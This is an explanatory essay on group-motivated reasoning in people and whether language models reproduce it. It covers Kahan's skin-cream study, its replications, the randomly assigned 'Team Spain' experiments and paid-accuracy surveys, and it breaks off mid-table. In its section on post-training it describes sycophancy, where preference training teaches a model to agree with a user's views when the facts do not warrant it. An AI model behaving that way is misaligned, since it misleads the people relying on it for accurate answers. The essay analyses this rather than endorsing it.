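# Do language models reproduce group-motivated reasoning without having group motives?

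## What is group-motivated reasoning, and how would we recognise it in a machine?

Group-motivated reasoning is the habit of judging evidence by how well it suits one's own group, such as a political party, religion or nation. Psychologists have studied it in people for decades and still disagree about how much of it comes from a wish to belong. More recently, researchers have begun to look for it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from vast amounts of human writing.

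Reactions to a shooting in January 2026 show the human pattern. On 7 January, an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed a 37-year-old woman, Renee Good, in Minneapolis, and bystanders filmed it. Quinnipiac University's *Majority of Voters Think Fatal Shooting of Minneapolis Woman by ICE Agent* (2026), a survey of registered voters over the following days, found that 83% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats had seen a video of the shooting, and that 77% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats thought it was justified. The parties also disagreed about physical facts. In YouGov's *How watching video of the Minneapolis ICE shooting affects Americans' polarized views* (2026), 53% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats said that Good was trying to run over an agent with her car. YouGov offered a random half of its respondents two short videos before asking their views. Among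 Republicans who watched them, 24% called the shooting unjustified, compared with 16% of Republicans who weren't offered the videos, but the gap between the parties stayed wide.

One popular explanation is that people side with their group because dissent can strain their relationships. A Republican who says the agent was in the wrong may annoy friends and family, and so may a Democrat who says the opposite, but neither has any say in what happens to the agent.

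That explanation is hard to apply to machines, because a language model has no friends to lose. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told models to answer as a neutral social media user, or as one with left-leaning or right-leaning views. The neutral users generally did not endorse messages that relied on persuasion techniques. The partisan users polarised, particularly over those messages. If models produce the partisan pattern without having friends to lose, either the pattern never needed a social motive, or models produce it in a different way than people do.

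### Wanting the truth and wanting an answer

The vocabulary for this subject comes largely from the psychologist Ziva Kunda. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) defined a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning. A person with an *accuracy goal* wants the correct conclusion, whatever it is, while a person with a *directional goal* wants a particular conclusion. Kunda called both kinds of reasoning motivated, but later writers usually keep *motivated reasoning* for the directional kind, in which wanting a certain conclusion shapes how the person handles the evidence.

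Kunda argues that people cannot simply believe what they like. They look for a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and what they want to believe influences that search. In one set of experiments, researchers led some people to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was. The first group was quicker to recall examples of their own introverted behaviour. But people's self-image shifted only as far as their memories allowed, so extraverts in every condition still rated themselves as more extraverted than introverts did.

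Experimenters create an accuracy goal by making errors matter more to people without making any one answer more attractive, for instance by telling them that they will have to justify their judgement to others. People then rely less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. The announcement helped when it came before people saw the information but had no effect when it came afterwards, which suggests that it changed how they took the information in rather than how they chose to report it. Accuracy goals help only people who have a better method available and recognise it as better. Kunda cites a case in which trying harder made people's judgements worse because they gave weight to irrelevant details.

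A *group motive* is a directional goal with a social source: a current interest in belonging to a group, pleasing it or defending it, which changes what one concludes. The philosophical paper *Socially adaptive belief* argues that people sometimes form beliefs based on how they unconsciously expect others to reward or punish them for those beliefs. The legal scholar Dan Kahan uses "identity-protective cognition" for the variety that protects one's standing in a group with shared beliefs. The interest must be current, so a man who adopted his party's opinions at twenty and has not thought about them since may be badly biased at sixty without having a group motive.

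### Why disagreement is weak evidence of a motive

Some arithmetic helps here. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, starts from Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

The prior odds are what a person believed beforehand. The likelihood ratio is the weight of the new evidence, or how many times more consistent it is with a claim than with the rival claim. Kahan imagines a study with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the view that humans are the main cause of climate change. Daphne, a Democrat, starts at odds of 0.5 to 1 and ends at 1.5 to 1, so she now thinks the view is more likely true than false. Rita, a Republican, starts at 0.01 to 1 and ends at 0.03 to 1, so she still rejects it. Both women gave the study the same weight, but a pollster who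 counted believers would find that the parties had moved apart after reading it.

Motivated reasoning would show up in the weight itself. Suppose Rita gives the study a weight of 1, which amounts to none, but would have given it 3 if it had suited her party. The gap between those weights is a *congruence effect*, the difference between how someone judges evidence when it suits a group and when it does not. To measure one, an experimenter holds the evidence fixed and changes what it means for the group. In *They Saw a Protest*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues showed people a video of a demonstration and told half of them that it took place outside an abortion clinic and the other half that it was outside a military recruitment centre. Viewers who shared an outlook but had heard different descriptions disagreed sharply about whether the protesters had obstructed and threatened pedestrians.

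Even this could have an innocent explanation. On the *differential-knowledge account*, partisans disagree because they have learned different things, not because they want different conclusions. A viewer who sincerely believes that anti-abortion protesters are aggressive will see an ambiguous shove as aggressive. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object that in the most common experimental designs, researchers who change a study's conclusion, or the party that endorses a policy, also change things other than the motive that affect reasoning. The philosopher Williams (2023), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, believes that partisan motives are real, but concedes that the standard experiments fit both accounts. The Minneapolis polls also fit both, since Republicans and Democrats may well have already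 held different beliefs about ICE and its critics when they watched the same clip.

### How a language model comes to have opinions

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes *pretraining*, one stage of building a language model, as learning to predict what comes next. Given a passage of text, a neural network assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Software then adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the real continuation more probable, and repeats this over a vast body of writing. Information about a writer's political identity helps with this task. After the words "As a lifelong Republican, I think the new tax bill", some continuations are much more common than others, and a network can learn this pattern and predict better without having a view of its own about tax.

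*Post-training* turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers usually begin by training the network to produce text like examples of good answers. They then collect *preference data*, which record the answer that people, or another model, preferred from two or more options, and train the network to produce answers like the preferred ones. For tasks with a checkable result, such as a sum or a computer program, they can reward correct output directly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, preference training can teach *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with a user's stated or presumed views when the facts do not warrant it.

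When training ends, developers normally fix the network's internal numbers. From then on a reply that delights a user earns the model nothing, and one that offends costs it nothing. Whatever social pressure shaped the output acted earlier, on the people who wrote the text or through the people who compared the answers. (Whether a history of reward can itself amount to a motive is a philosophical dispute of its own.)

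A *persona* is an identity that a prompt tells a model to adopt, such as a conservative pensioner or a left-wing student. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines the term more broadly, as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes, and inferring these makes the speaker's text easier to predict. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, a model without a persona, meaning a post-trained model that nobody has given an identity, still plays the Assistant by default.

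The phrase "base model" causes confusion in this literature because papers use it differently. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) use "base LLMs" for finished assistants without a persona, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses "base model" for a network that has had no post-training, or a *pretrained-only model*. The two kinds of model can behave quite differently. If base models in Pate and colleagues' sense do not reason like partisans, pretraining may still have instilled the habit and post-training then suppressed it.

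### Biased output, rationalisation and motive

Calling a model a motivated reasoner could mean that its output is biased, that it reaches that output by something like human rationalisation, or that a motive drives it. People easily confuse these claims because all three are supposed to be true of a human partisan, but even in humans one can be true without the others. Someone who has read a single newspaper for thirty years may give biased answers while reasoning in good faith. A hired press secretary constantly looks for justifications, but does it for a salary and would do the same for the other party for equal pay.

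Biased output, rationalisation and motive each need different evidence. A congruence effect is enough to establish biased output. To test for one, researchers can ask a model to rate the same study twice, with the party that benefits swapped, and compare the ratings. Rationalisation is a claim about how the model reaches its answer. If Kunda's description of people applied to models, we would expect a rationalising model to use what it has learned selectively, scrutinise unwelcome evidence more than welcome evidence, and lose its bias once the facts were too clear to dispute. The reasoning that many current models write out before they answer is not conclusive evidence of this process, because the written steps need not be what produced the answer. To show a motive, researchers have to change the motive itself by changing what the group would reward, keep the evidence and background knowledge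 the same, and see whether the conclusion changes.

Besides group motive and differential knowledge, two things could explain a model's bias. In *imitation of text*, the model continues a passage as the people in its training data would have, including their partisanship. In *learned approval-seeking*, preference training has favoured answers that suit whoever is asking. Four experimental changes help distinguish these explanations.

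| Explanation | (a) An experimenter assigns a group at random | (b) Accuracy earns a reward | (c) The social payoff changes | (d) The group's observed behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group motive | Judgement tilts towards the new group once membership matters | Bias shrinks if the reward outweighs the value of belonging | Bias grows, shrinks or reverses with the payoff | Some change, since behaviour shows what the group approves of, but loyalty persists |
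| Differential knowledge | No tilt, because a label carries no facts | Little change, because a reward cannot supply missing facts | No change | Change only where the behaviour is evidence about the question |
| Imitation of text | Tilt if the label resembles groups that take sides in the training text; wording matters | Change only so far as people in the text answer differently when accuracy pays | Change follows the description of a payoff, real or not | Output copies the new behaviour, even against the model's own group |
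| Learned approval-seeking | Little tilt towards the model's own label, much towards the user's group | A promise in the prompt does little; retraining on correctness shrinks the bias | Bias follows what the user seems to want to hear | Change only where the behaviour reveals what the user wants |

The classic tool is the *minimal group*, which is defined by an arbitrary label, with no shared history or interests. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) describes the usual task, in which experimenters randomly assign people to Group A or Group B and ask them to divide resources between a member of each. People often favour their own group. Random assignment is useful because it does not give the two groups different histories.

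Rewarding accuracy is an imperfect test of motivated reasoning. Given the limits Kunda identified on accuracy goals, a person's bias may survive a reward because they lack a better method rather than because they want a particular conclusion. For a model, a promise of payment in a prompt is only more text. The equivalent of paying a person for correct answers is changing what training rewards, and few experimenters outside the large developers can do that to a leading model.

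Imitation also makes the first three columns harder to interpret. Human writing is full of people who rally to a new team, think harder when money is at stake and keep quiet in front of the boss, so a good enough imitator would behave in all three tests as if it had a group motive. The fourth column is better at distinguishing imitation from a motive. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, put copies of a model into two arbitrarily named teams to divide points, and in some runs replaced the record of past rounds with a script. In one script each team favours itself, in another everyone splits evenly, and in a third the model's own team favours its rivals. After reading the third script, a model with some loyalty of its own should keep favouring its team, or at least hesitate, while one that copies what it has read should start favouring the rivals. But the game involves dividing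 points rather than weighing evidence, and a model might copy its team's habits there and still judge a scientific study on its merits.

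## Do people reason badly about politics in order to belong?

The case for a group motive is that being wrong about a political question usually does a person less harm than disagreeing with their group. Imagine an accountant in a conservative town who wonders whether humans are warming the planet. Her getting the answer wrong won't change the climate, but if she tells her friends something they regard as liberal nonsense, she may lose a few of them, and perhaps some clients. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) argue in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* that ordinary citizens are in her position on any factual question that has become partisan. They can lose trust, reputation and even work if they hold an opinion at odds with their group's, and identity-protective cognition prevents those losses by steering them away from such opinions.

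Kahan and colleagues think this is rational for the individual but potentially disastrous for everyone together, because a country full of people who reason this way will be slow to agree on facts that affect them all. They also think it is rare. Americans don't split by party over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, and people who understand science better generally use that understanding to get better answers to such questions. This kind of reasoning appears when a position on a factual question becomes a sign of loyalty. Anyone can work out what their friends think about climate change, but people with scientific training can also use it to find support for the group's view that their friends would have missed.

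The psychologists Van Bavel and Pereira (2018) propose a more general model in *The Partisan Brain*. In their model, the brain values each candidate belief by the benefits likely to follow from holding it, compares the values, settles on a belief and then learns from the outcome. The benefits include being right, belonging, status, a sense of certainty and the defence of one's moral values. Beliefs depart from the facts when the other benefits together outweigh being right.

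In a series of studies on welfare policy, liberals preferred a generous policy and conservatives a strict one when they didn't know which party supported it. When told which party supported it, participants mostly followed their own party, even against their ideology. In research on false memories, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to falsely remember George W. Bush being on holiday during Hurricane Katrina, and Republicans were more likely to falsely remember Barack Obama shaking hands with the president of Iran.

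These findings fit the model, but they don't rule out other explanations. Van Bavel and Pereira acknowledge a rival explanation of the party effect, in which people treat their party's endorsement as a shortcut. They assume that the party has presumably looked into the matter and shares their values, so it is probably right. Someone who reasons this way may be lazy or too trusting, but needn't want any particular answer. The model's long list of goals is also a weakness, because it's hard to think of a bias that one of them couldn't explain afterwards.

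Both accounts need to explain how a social reward could influence what a person sincerely believes, and not just what they say. In *Socially adaptive belief*, Daniel Williams argues that it does so through unconscious expectations of reward and punishment. The accountant finds the sceptical articles more convincing without ever deciding to doubt the climate science for her friends' sake, and she would be offended by the suggestion that her friends had influenced her. Williams thinks the same mechanism helps to explain why people hold flattering illusions about themselves and invent reasons for what they have done. His argument gives reasons to expect that minds work this way, but it is largely theoretical and needs to be tested by experiment.

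### The skin-cream problem

In the best-known experiment, Kahan and colleagues tested 1,111 American adults in the spring of 2013. They first used nine word problems to measure each person's *numeracy*, meaning both skill with numbers and the habit of using them carefully. The average score was 3.7. Each participant then read about an invented study and said what its results showed.

Some participants in the study were given a problem about a new cream for skin rashes. Some patients had used the cream for two weeks and others hadn't, and a table showed how many in each group got better or worse. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020), which later reused the problem, gives the figures. Participants had to work out the right-hand column below for themselves.

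| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 223 ÷ 298 = 74.8% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 107 ÷ 128 = 83.6% |

Of the people who used the cream, 74.8% got better, compared with 83.6% of those who didn't, so the cream's users were less likely to recover. Most people instead look at the largest number, the 223 users who got better, and conclude by one of two shortcuts that the cream works. Some compare 223 with the 75 users who got worse. But rashes often clear up by themselves, and the untreated patients had about five recoveries for every patient who got worse, compared with three among the cream's users. Others compare 223 with the 107 patients who recovered without the cream. But more than twice as many people used the cream, so we'd expect more recoveries among them even if it did nothing.

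Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. In a second version, they swapped the two column headings but not the numbers, so the cream was helpful but the shortcuts made it look harmful.

The remaining participants saw the same kind of table with a different story. A city government was considering a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public, and researchers had counted how many cities with and without such a ban saw crime fall and how many saw it rise. A correct reading showed that cities with a ban were more likely to see crime fall in one version, which would please most liberals, and more likely to see it rise in the other, which would please most conservatives.

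The experiment tested identity-protective cognition against what Kahan and colleagues call the *science comprehension thesis*, that the public disagrees about scientific questions because many people don't understand the science. If poor understanding were the only cause, highly numerate Democrats and Republicans should have agreed more about the gun table than less numerate ones did, but if people use their abilities to protect their standing, the highly numerate should have disagreed more.

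Across all versions of the problem, 59% of participants got the answer wrong, which is worse than chance. In the skin cream version, numeracy helped and politics made no difference. Among the top tenth for numeracy, 75% found the right answer in the skin cream version, compared with only 57% in the gun ban version.

Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how likely people were to find the right answer when it suited their politics and when it didn't. Among people with low numeracy (three correct answers on the numeracy test), partisans were 25 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics. Among people with high numeracy (seven correct answers), the gap was 45 points.

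The gap grew because numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited a person's politics. Highly numerate liberals were 32 percentage points more likely than less numerate ones to recognize that the ban had reduced crime, but only 11 points more likely to recognize that it had increased crime. For conservatives, the advantage was 21 points when the ban had increased crime and 3 points when it had reduced crime. The 11-point and 3-point differences are within the margin of error.

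Kahan and colleagues explain the pattern by proposing that people stop thinking once they reach a conclusion they like. A conservative glances at a table in which the biggest number appears to favour the ban, dislikes the conclusion and looks harder. If she is good with numbers, she discovers that the ban failed. Had the biggest number counted against the ban, she would have accepted her first impression, which would have been wrong. The pattern also rules out the possibility that partisans simply ticked their party's answer without reading the table, because then the less numerate would have done as well as the highly numerate whenever that answer was correct.

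### Do better reasoners polarise more?

Two findings from this experiment are often reported together but have fared very differently in later studies. The first is that people read a table less accurately when they dislike what it shows, and the second is that being good with numbers makes this worse. Only the second is surprising, and the initial evidence for it was fairly thin. The 45-point and 25-point gaps differ by 20 points, with a margin of error of 16 points either way, so the true difference could plausibly have been as low as 4 points.

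Connor and colleagues list four early replications and count all of them as successes. The four include a direct replication by Kahan and Peters with 1,596 people, a study by Washburn and Skitka with 1,347 people that added issues such as health care and same-sex marriage, and an Australian version by Nurse and Grant about climate change with 504 people.

Connor and colleagues then gave the problem to 746 participants in Europe, most of them British. They replaced the gun ban with a strict immigration policy that was supposed to reduce radicalisation. People were again less likely to use their numerical ability on evidence that went against their outlook, but there was no sign that the most numerate were more divided than everyone else. The researchers had planned for 1,600 participants but ran short of money, which weakens the study. They also asked everyone to spend time researching the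 topic online before seeing the table, which the original experiment didn't do.

Persson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, ran a more demanding test with a large sample. They fixed their analysis plan in advance, which stops researchers from trying several analyses and reporting the one that works. They did not reproduce the numeracy finding. Neither did Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*, which covered five contentious issues with a nationally representative sample. Their participants read the table more accurately when the result suited their politics, but the more numerate participants were more accurate whether it suited them or not.

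Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*. They asked two samples of Americans (691 and 1,018 people) about 17 scientific claims that the public believes to be politically divisive. Democrats and Republicans gave very similar answers to most of them. People who reasoned better were generally more likely to accept the science, whatever their politics, and basic scientific knowledge was the most consistent predictor of what people believed. In two further experiments, the researchers asked people to evaluate arguments about climate change in a partisan way. If people use their reasoning ability to serve group loyalty, the best reasoners should have polarised most, but if anything they polarised less.

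The partisan gap in how people read evidence looks real, but the claim that ability widens it looks doubtful, at least as a general rule. This seriously weakens the theory of identity-protective cognition, because its prediction about numeracy distinguished it from the simpler idea that people misunderstand science. The remaining bias towards congenial results has more than one possible explanation.

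### What people already knew

The differential-knowledge account is an alternative to both ignorance and motivated reasoning, and Tappin, Pennycook and Rand raise it as an objection to all experiments of this kind.

The skin-cream experiment can't rule out that people's prior beliefs explain its results. Suppose a conservative has sincerely believed for years that gun bans fail. When a table seems to show that a ban worked, she has good reason to suspect she has misread it, just as someone who adds up a restaurant bill and gets £900 for two pizzas has good reason to add it up again. If she is numerate, a second look will reveal the right answer. When the table seems to confirm what she already thought, she has no reason to check. This explanation includes every step of Kahan's, even the extra advantage for the numerate, except the wish to protect her identity.

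Kahan and colleagues themselves use similar reasoning to explain an unexpected result. People of average politics and average numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when the gun ban had increased crime than when it had reduced it. They suggest that many participants, of various political views, expected the ban to be ineffective, and that this expectation affected how they read the table. If expectations can affect how people in the political middle read the table, they can presumably affect how partisans read it too.

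Prior beliefs can also produce bias in how people judge the quality of a study. Let's say that Ruth thinks there is an 80% chance that a handgun ban would reduce crime, and Tom thinks there is a 20% chance. They read that a new study has found that a ban reduces crime. Neither knows anything about the researchers. Both start by assuming a 50% chance that the study is sound, in which case it reports the truth, and a 50% chance that it is worthless, in which case its result is as good as a coin toss. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the study is sound, now that they know what it found:

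*Ruth: (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.62*

*Tom: (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.29*

Ruth now thinks the study is probably sound, and Tom thinks it is probably worthless. If the study had found the opposite, their judgments would have been reversed. A psychologist who asked them to rate its quality would find a textbook congruence effect, even though neither cares which answer is true.

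Ruth and Tom also both take the evidence into account. The study's result is three times as likely if the ban works as if it doesn't (0.75 against 0.25), and both of them give it that weight. Ruth's confidence that the ban works rises from 80% to 92%, and Tom's from 20% to 43%. Tom can rate the study as poor and still be partly persuaded by it, so we can't infer much from his low rating about whether he was reasoning in good faith.

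A defender of group motives can reply that the account doesn't explain why Ruth and Tom started so far apart. Perhaps each chose newspapers that their friends approved of, and so the social motive shaped their views years ago through what they read. That may well be true of many people. But it would mean that they now reason fairly from skewed information, and changing their present incentives wouldn't help much.

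Partisans might also want to protect their values, not only their group. Someone may dislike a finding because it offends a belief in equality or in authority that she would hold even if her party disappeared. *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* points out that party loyalty and political values are hard to separate in the United States, where the two are closely correlated and where many of these experiments were run. In *Identity concerns drive belief*, Pereira, Harris and Van Bavel (2023) tested whether people prefer political news that supports their values, fits the stereotypes they already hold, or makes their own party look good and the other side look bad. Pereira and colleagues favour the last explanation, but they studied real parties, whose supporters have also spent years reading different things.

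### Team Spain and Team Greece

To remove the influence of those years of reading, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, created partisans from scratch. They ran two experiments with a total of 1,411 American adults, whom they recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, participants took what Hubeny calls a "phony personality test", like those people share on social media. The test supposedly showed whether they belonged on Team Spain, on Team Greece or on no team, but the researchers had assigned them at random.

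Participants then judged whether a series of statements were true or false. Some were favorable to Spain, such as the claim that it has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece, and others were favorable to Greece. Participants had been assigned to teams at random, and the researchers report no differences in prior knowledge.

They analysed the answers with *signal detection theory*, which separates two things that can affect a true-or-false judgement. *Sensitivity* is how well a person tells true statements from false ones. The *acceptance threshold* is how convincing a statement has to seem before the person will call it true, so someone with a lower threshold accepts more statements, both true and false.

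Researchers calculate both from the share of true statements a person accepts (hits) and the share of false statements they accept (false alarms).

*sensitivity = z(hits) − z(false alarms)*

*threshold = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]*

Here *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. In an invented example, a member of Team Spain judges 100 true and 100 false statements that flatter Spain, and 100 of each that flatter Greece.

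| Statements that flatter | True ones accepted | False ones accepted | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 80 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 1.04 | −0.32 |
| Greece | 58 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 1.04 | +0.32 |

She is equally good at telling truth from falsehood in both rows. But she needs less evidence to accept a claim about Spain than one about Greece, so she accepts more than twice as many false claims about Spain as about Greece. If she had instead known more about Spain, she might have accepted 80 of the true statements in the top row and only 20 of the false ones, which gives a sensitivity of 1.68 and a threshold of zero.

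Hubeny and colleagues found the pattern in the table. Participants had lower thresholds for statements that suited their team than for statements that didn't.

Assigning people to teams at random matters because real partisans might have different thresholds even without a group motive. A Spaniard who grew up on flattering schoolbooks would also accept more pro-Spanish claims, true and false alike, because they would fit what she had learned. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* tested real political loyalties. People were much more inclined to believe politicians' statements that matched their own politics (an effect size of about 0.66), but only slightly better at telling which of those statements were true (about 0.08). This looks a lot like the Team Spain result, but in real politics both a group motive and a lifetime of one-sided news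 could lower the threshold, and these figures can't separate their effects.

The experiments with random teams are the best evidence so far that bias towards a group doesn't need a difference in knowledge. It is less clear that they support the belonging account in particular. Kahan's accountant risks losing her friends, but a member of Team Spain has never met her teammates, never will, and loses nothing by rejecting a flattering claim about Spain. If fear of rejection causes her bias, it must be a habit so ingrained that it persists even when nobody can reject her. A simpler explanation is that people like to think well of anything connected with themselves, and a personality test has just told them they have a connection with Spain. Williams has argued for another explanation in later work on partisanship. He says attachment to a group makes people want to advance its interests, so they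 automatically argue its case, like press secretaries. Either motive would count as a directional goal, but only Williams's is much of a group motive, and neither depends on keeping one's friends.

We also can't infer the size of the bias in real politics from these results. Few Americans know how many Nobel Prizes Spain has won, so a slight preference may be enough to tip a guess. Opinions about abortion or immigration rest on much more information, so a motive could have less influence on them. But the motive itself could be much stronger, because a real party offers friendships, status and a moral outlook, while Team Spain offers only a label. Hubeny and colleagues show that motivation can produce partisan bias when knowledge is equal, but because they deliberately removed differences in knowledge, they don't show how much of the bias between actual Democrats and Republicans comes from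 motivation. To estimate that share, researchers have to work with real partisans and change what those partisans stand to gain, for instance by paying them to be right.

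## Does human bias shrink when the incentives change?

U.S. unemployment fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, under Republican president Ronald Reagan. In a 1988 national survey, more than 80% of strong Republicans said that unemployment had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) suggest in *You Cannot be Serious* that answers like these don't always show what people believe. A survey normally pays nothing for a correct answer, and a Democrat may enjoy denying Reagan the credit. Political scientists call it *expressive responding*, or cheerleading, when people give the answer that supports their side instead of the one they believe.

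Prior and colleagues tested the idea by paying people for correct answers. They ran experiments in two nationally representative surveys, with 618 Americans in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008, both while George W. Bush was president. Each survey asked five questions about facts such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. Randomly selected participants could earn $1 for each correct answer in 2004, or $2 in 2008.

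The researchers measured bias as the gap between how often partisans made mistakes that suited their party and how often they made mistakes that didn't. For a Republican, guessing that unemployment was lower than it really was suited her party, and guessing too high didn't. Without payment, 39.6% of partisans' answers were mistakes that suited their party and 28.1% were mistakes that didn't, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. With payment, the bias was 6.1 points. That 5.4-point fall has a margin of error of about 5 points, so payment may have removed almost none of the bias or almost all of it.

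In 2008, some participants got a message instead of money. It said the questions had right and wrong answers and that it was really important to answer as accurately as possible. Bias was 9.9 points with neither, 3.8 points with money and 3.4 points with the message. Few people would give up a deep conviction because a survey asked them to be accurate, so at least some of these partisans can't have been very attached to their answers.

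In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues report two similar experiments, one in a 2008 election survey and the other in 2012 on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Paying for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by slightly more than half. In the second experiment, they also paid people for answering "don't know", and the gap shrank further.

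Some invented numbers show why paying people to admit ignorance might help. Suppose a Democrat enjoys giving an answer that embarrasses a Republican president about as much as she would enjoy 20 cents. She will give that answer whenever

*value of cheering > payment × (chance the honest answer is right − chance the partisan answer is right)*

Suppose a survey pays $1 per correct answer, and a respondent gets 20 cents' worth of pleasure from giving the partisan answer. If she gives the honest answer a 70% chance of being right and the partisan answer 30%, the partisan answer costs her 40 cents on average, so she answers honestly. If she has no idea which of four answers is right, each has a 25% chance, and giving the partisan answer costs her nothing, even if the payment rises to $100. If the survey pays $1 for a correct answer and 50 cents for "don't know", she does better by choosing "don't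 know", because a partisan guess is worth 45 cents to her, 25 cents in expected payment and 20 cents in pleasure.

Bullock and colleagues conclude that the gulf in factual beliefs between the parties "may be more illusory than real". They also find that Americans know little about politics but often recognise that they don't know.

### Cheering or thinking harder

Bias may fall when people are paid for correct answers for either of two reasons. They may have known the right answer all along but given the one that favored their side until money was at stake. Or they may have believed their first answer, and the money made them think harder. Prior and colleagues describe a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate but reasons that it must be high because a Republican is in the White House. She reaches that answer in a second and may well believe it. If a correct answer is worth $2, she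 might search her memory for longer or look for a better way to guess.

Prior and colleagues call both of these *motivated responding* because both happen while someone is answering the question. They distinguish it from *motivated information processing*, in which people dismiss or play down unwelcome evidence. Money offered when people answer can correct the first much more easily than the second.

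The incentives reduced bias only among people who knew a fair amount about politics. Without incentives, more knowledgeable partisans were more biased, but with incentives this pattern disappeared. Knowledgeable partisans may just support their side more eagerly when nothing is at stake. People who knew little didn't become less biased, perhaps because they had no better information to draw on.

*Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence of harder thinking, from four experiments with a total of 3,364 American participants. People judged whether 16 political headlines were accurate. Half of the headlines were true, and half suited Democrats while the other half suited Republicans. In the first experiment, a randomly chosen half of the 462 participants could earn up to $1 for correct answers. Participants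 who weren't offered payment accepted an average of 1.91 more headlines that suited their own party than headlines that suited the other. Among those offered payment, the difference was 1.31, which is 31% smaller.

Most of that change came from people accepting true stories that suited their opponents. They accepted 38% of these without payment and 52% with it. Across the four experiments, payment had no clear effect on belief in false stories, even those that suited a person's own side. If people had only been pretending to believe those stories, we'd expect payment to reduce how often they accepted them. Paid participants also spent slightly longer on each headline, and few people reported misstating their beliefs to earn the money.

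Another worry is that people were guessing what fact-checkers would say. In the fourth experiment, with 983 people, Rathje and colleagues gave one group a short text instead of money, telling them that most people value accuracy and that sharing false content damages a person's reputation, and promising feedback on their answers. This group accepted 44% of the true stories that suited their opponents, compared with 35% in the control group and 49% in the paid group. But the text had no clear effect on partisan bias overall, and its warning about reputation also gave people a social incentive to be accurate.

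Rathje and colleagues conclude that partisan differences in what people believe don't come from knowledge alone. That seems right, since paying people to be accurate doesn't tell them which headlines are true. But it doesn't follow that people wanted to reach a partisan conclusion. They may have had too little interest in being right, rather than an interest in pleasing a group. Someone who is in a hurry and trusts whatever sounds like her usual newspaper will also be biased, and will also do better when she has a reason to slow down.

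### The bias that survives payment

Later experiments have found smaller effects. In *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior* (2021), Peterson and Iyengar let people look for information before answering each question. Payment reduced the gap between the parties only modestly and didn't change the partisan differences in where people looked. Peterson said in PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020) that the gap might shrink more on topics where being wrong has serious consequences.

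For *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment* (2022), Peterson and Iyengar surveyed 1,447 Democrats and Republicans about COVID-19 in July 2020. For each question, participants picked one of five news reports to read and then answered. Without payment, the parties' accuracy differed by an average of 29 percentage points. Offering 25 cents per correct answer raised accuracy by 1 point, which could be chance, and offering $1 raised it by 3 points. On other divisive topics, such as immigrant crime and climate change, the same payments raised accuracy by 5 and 4 points, so quadrupling the money made little difference.

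People's choice of reading may explain why. Republicans were 34 points more likely than Democrats to choose a right-leaning source, and money barely affected what people chose. The reports were real news coverage, and those from partisan outlets sometimes left out the fact needed to answer the question. An extra dollar can't do much to improve the answer of a Republican who trusts Fox News, reads its report and answers honestly. Peterson and Iyengar accept that their results are consistent with motivated reasoning, but also with people wanting to be accurate and trusting the wrong sources.

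Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, thought earlier researchers had made the task too easy by using claims that people might already have seen in the news. They took 20 politically sensitive findings from academic journals, rewrote each at tweet length and reversed half of them to make them false. Across three experiments, 1,344 American liberals and conservatives judged which were true.

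In the first experiment, with 350 people, paid participants gained 10 cents for each correct judgement and lost 10 cents for each mistake. In the second, with 402 people, the gain and the loss were each $1.50. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people called a message true when it suited their politics than when it didn't.

| Gain or loss per answer | Messages | Gap without payment | Gap with payment |
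|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | True | 28.2 | 19.3 |
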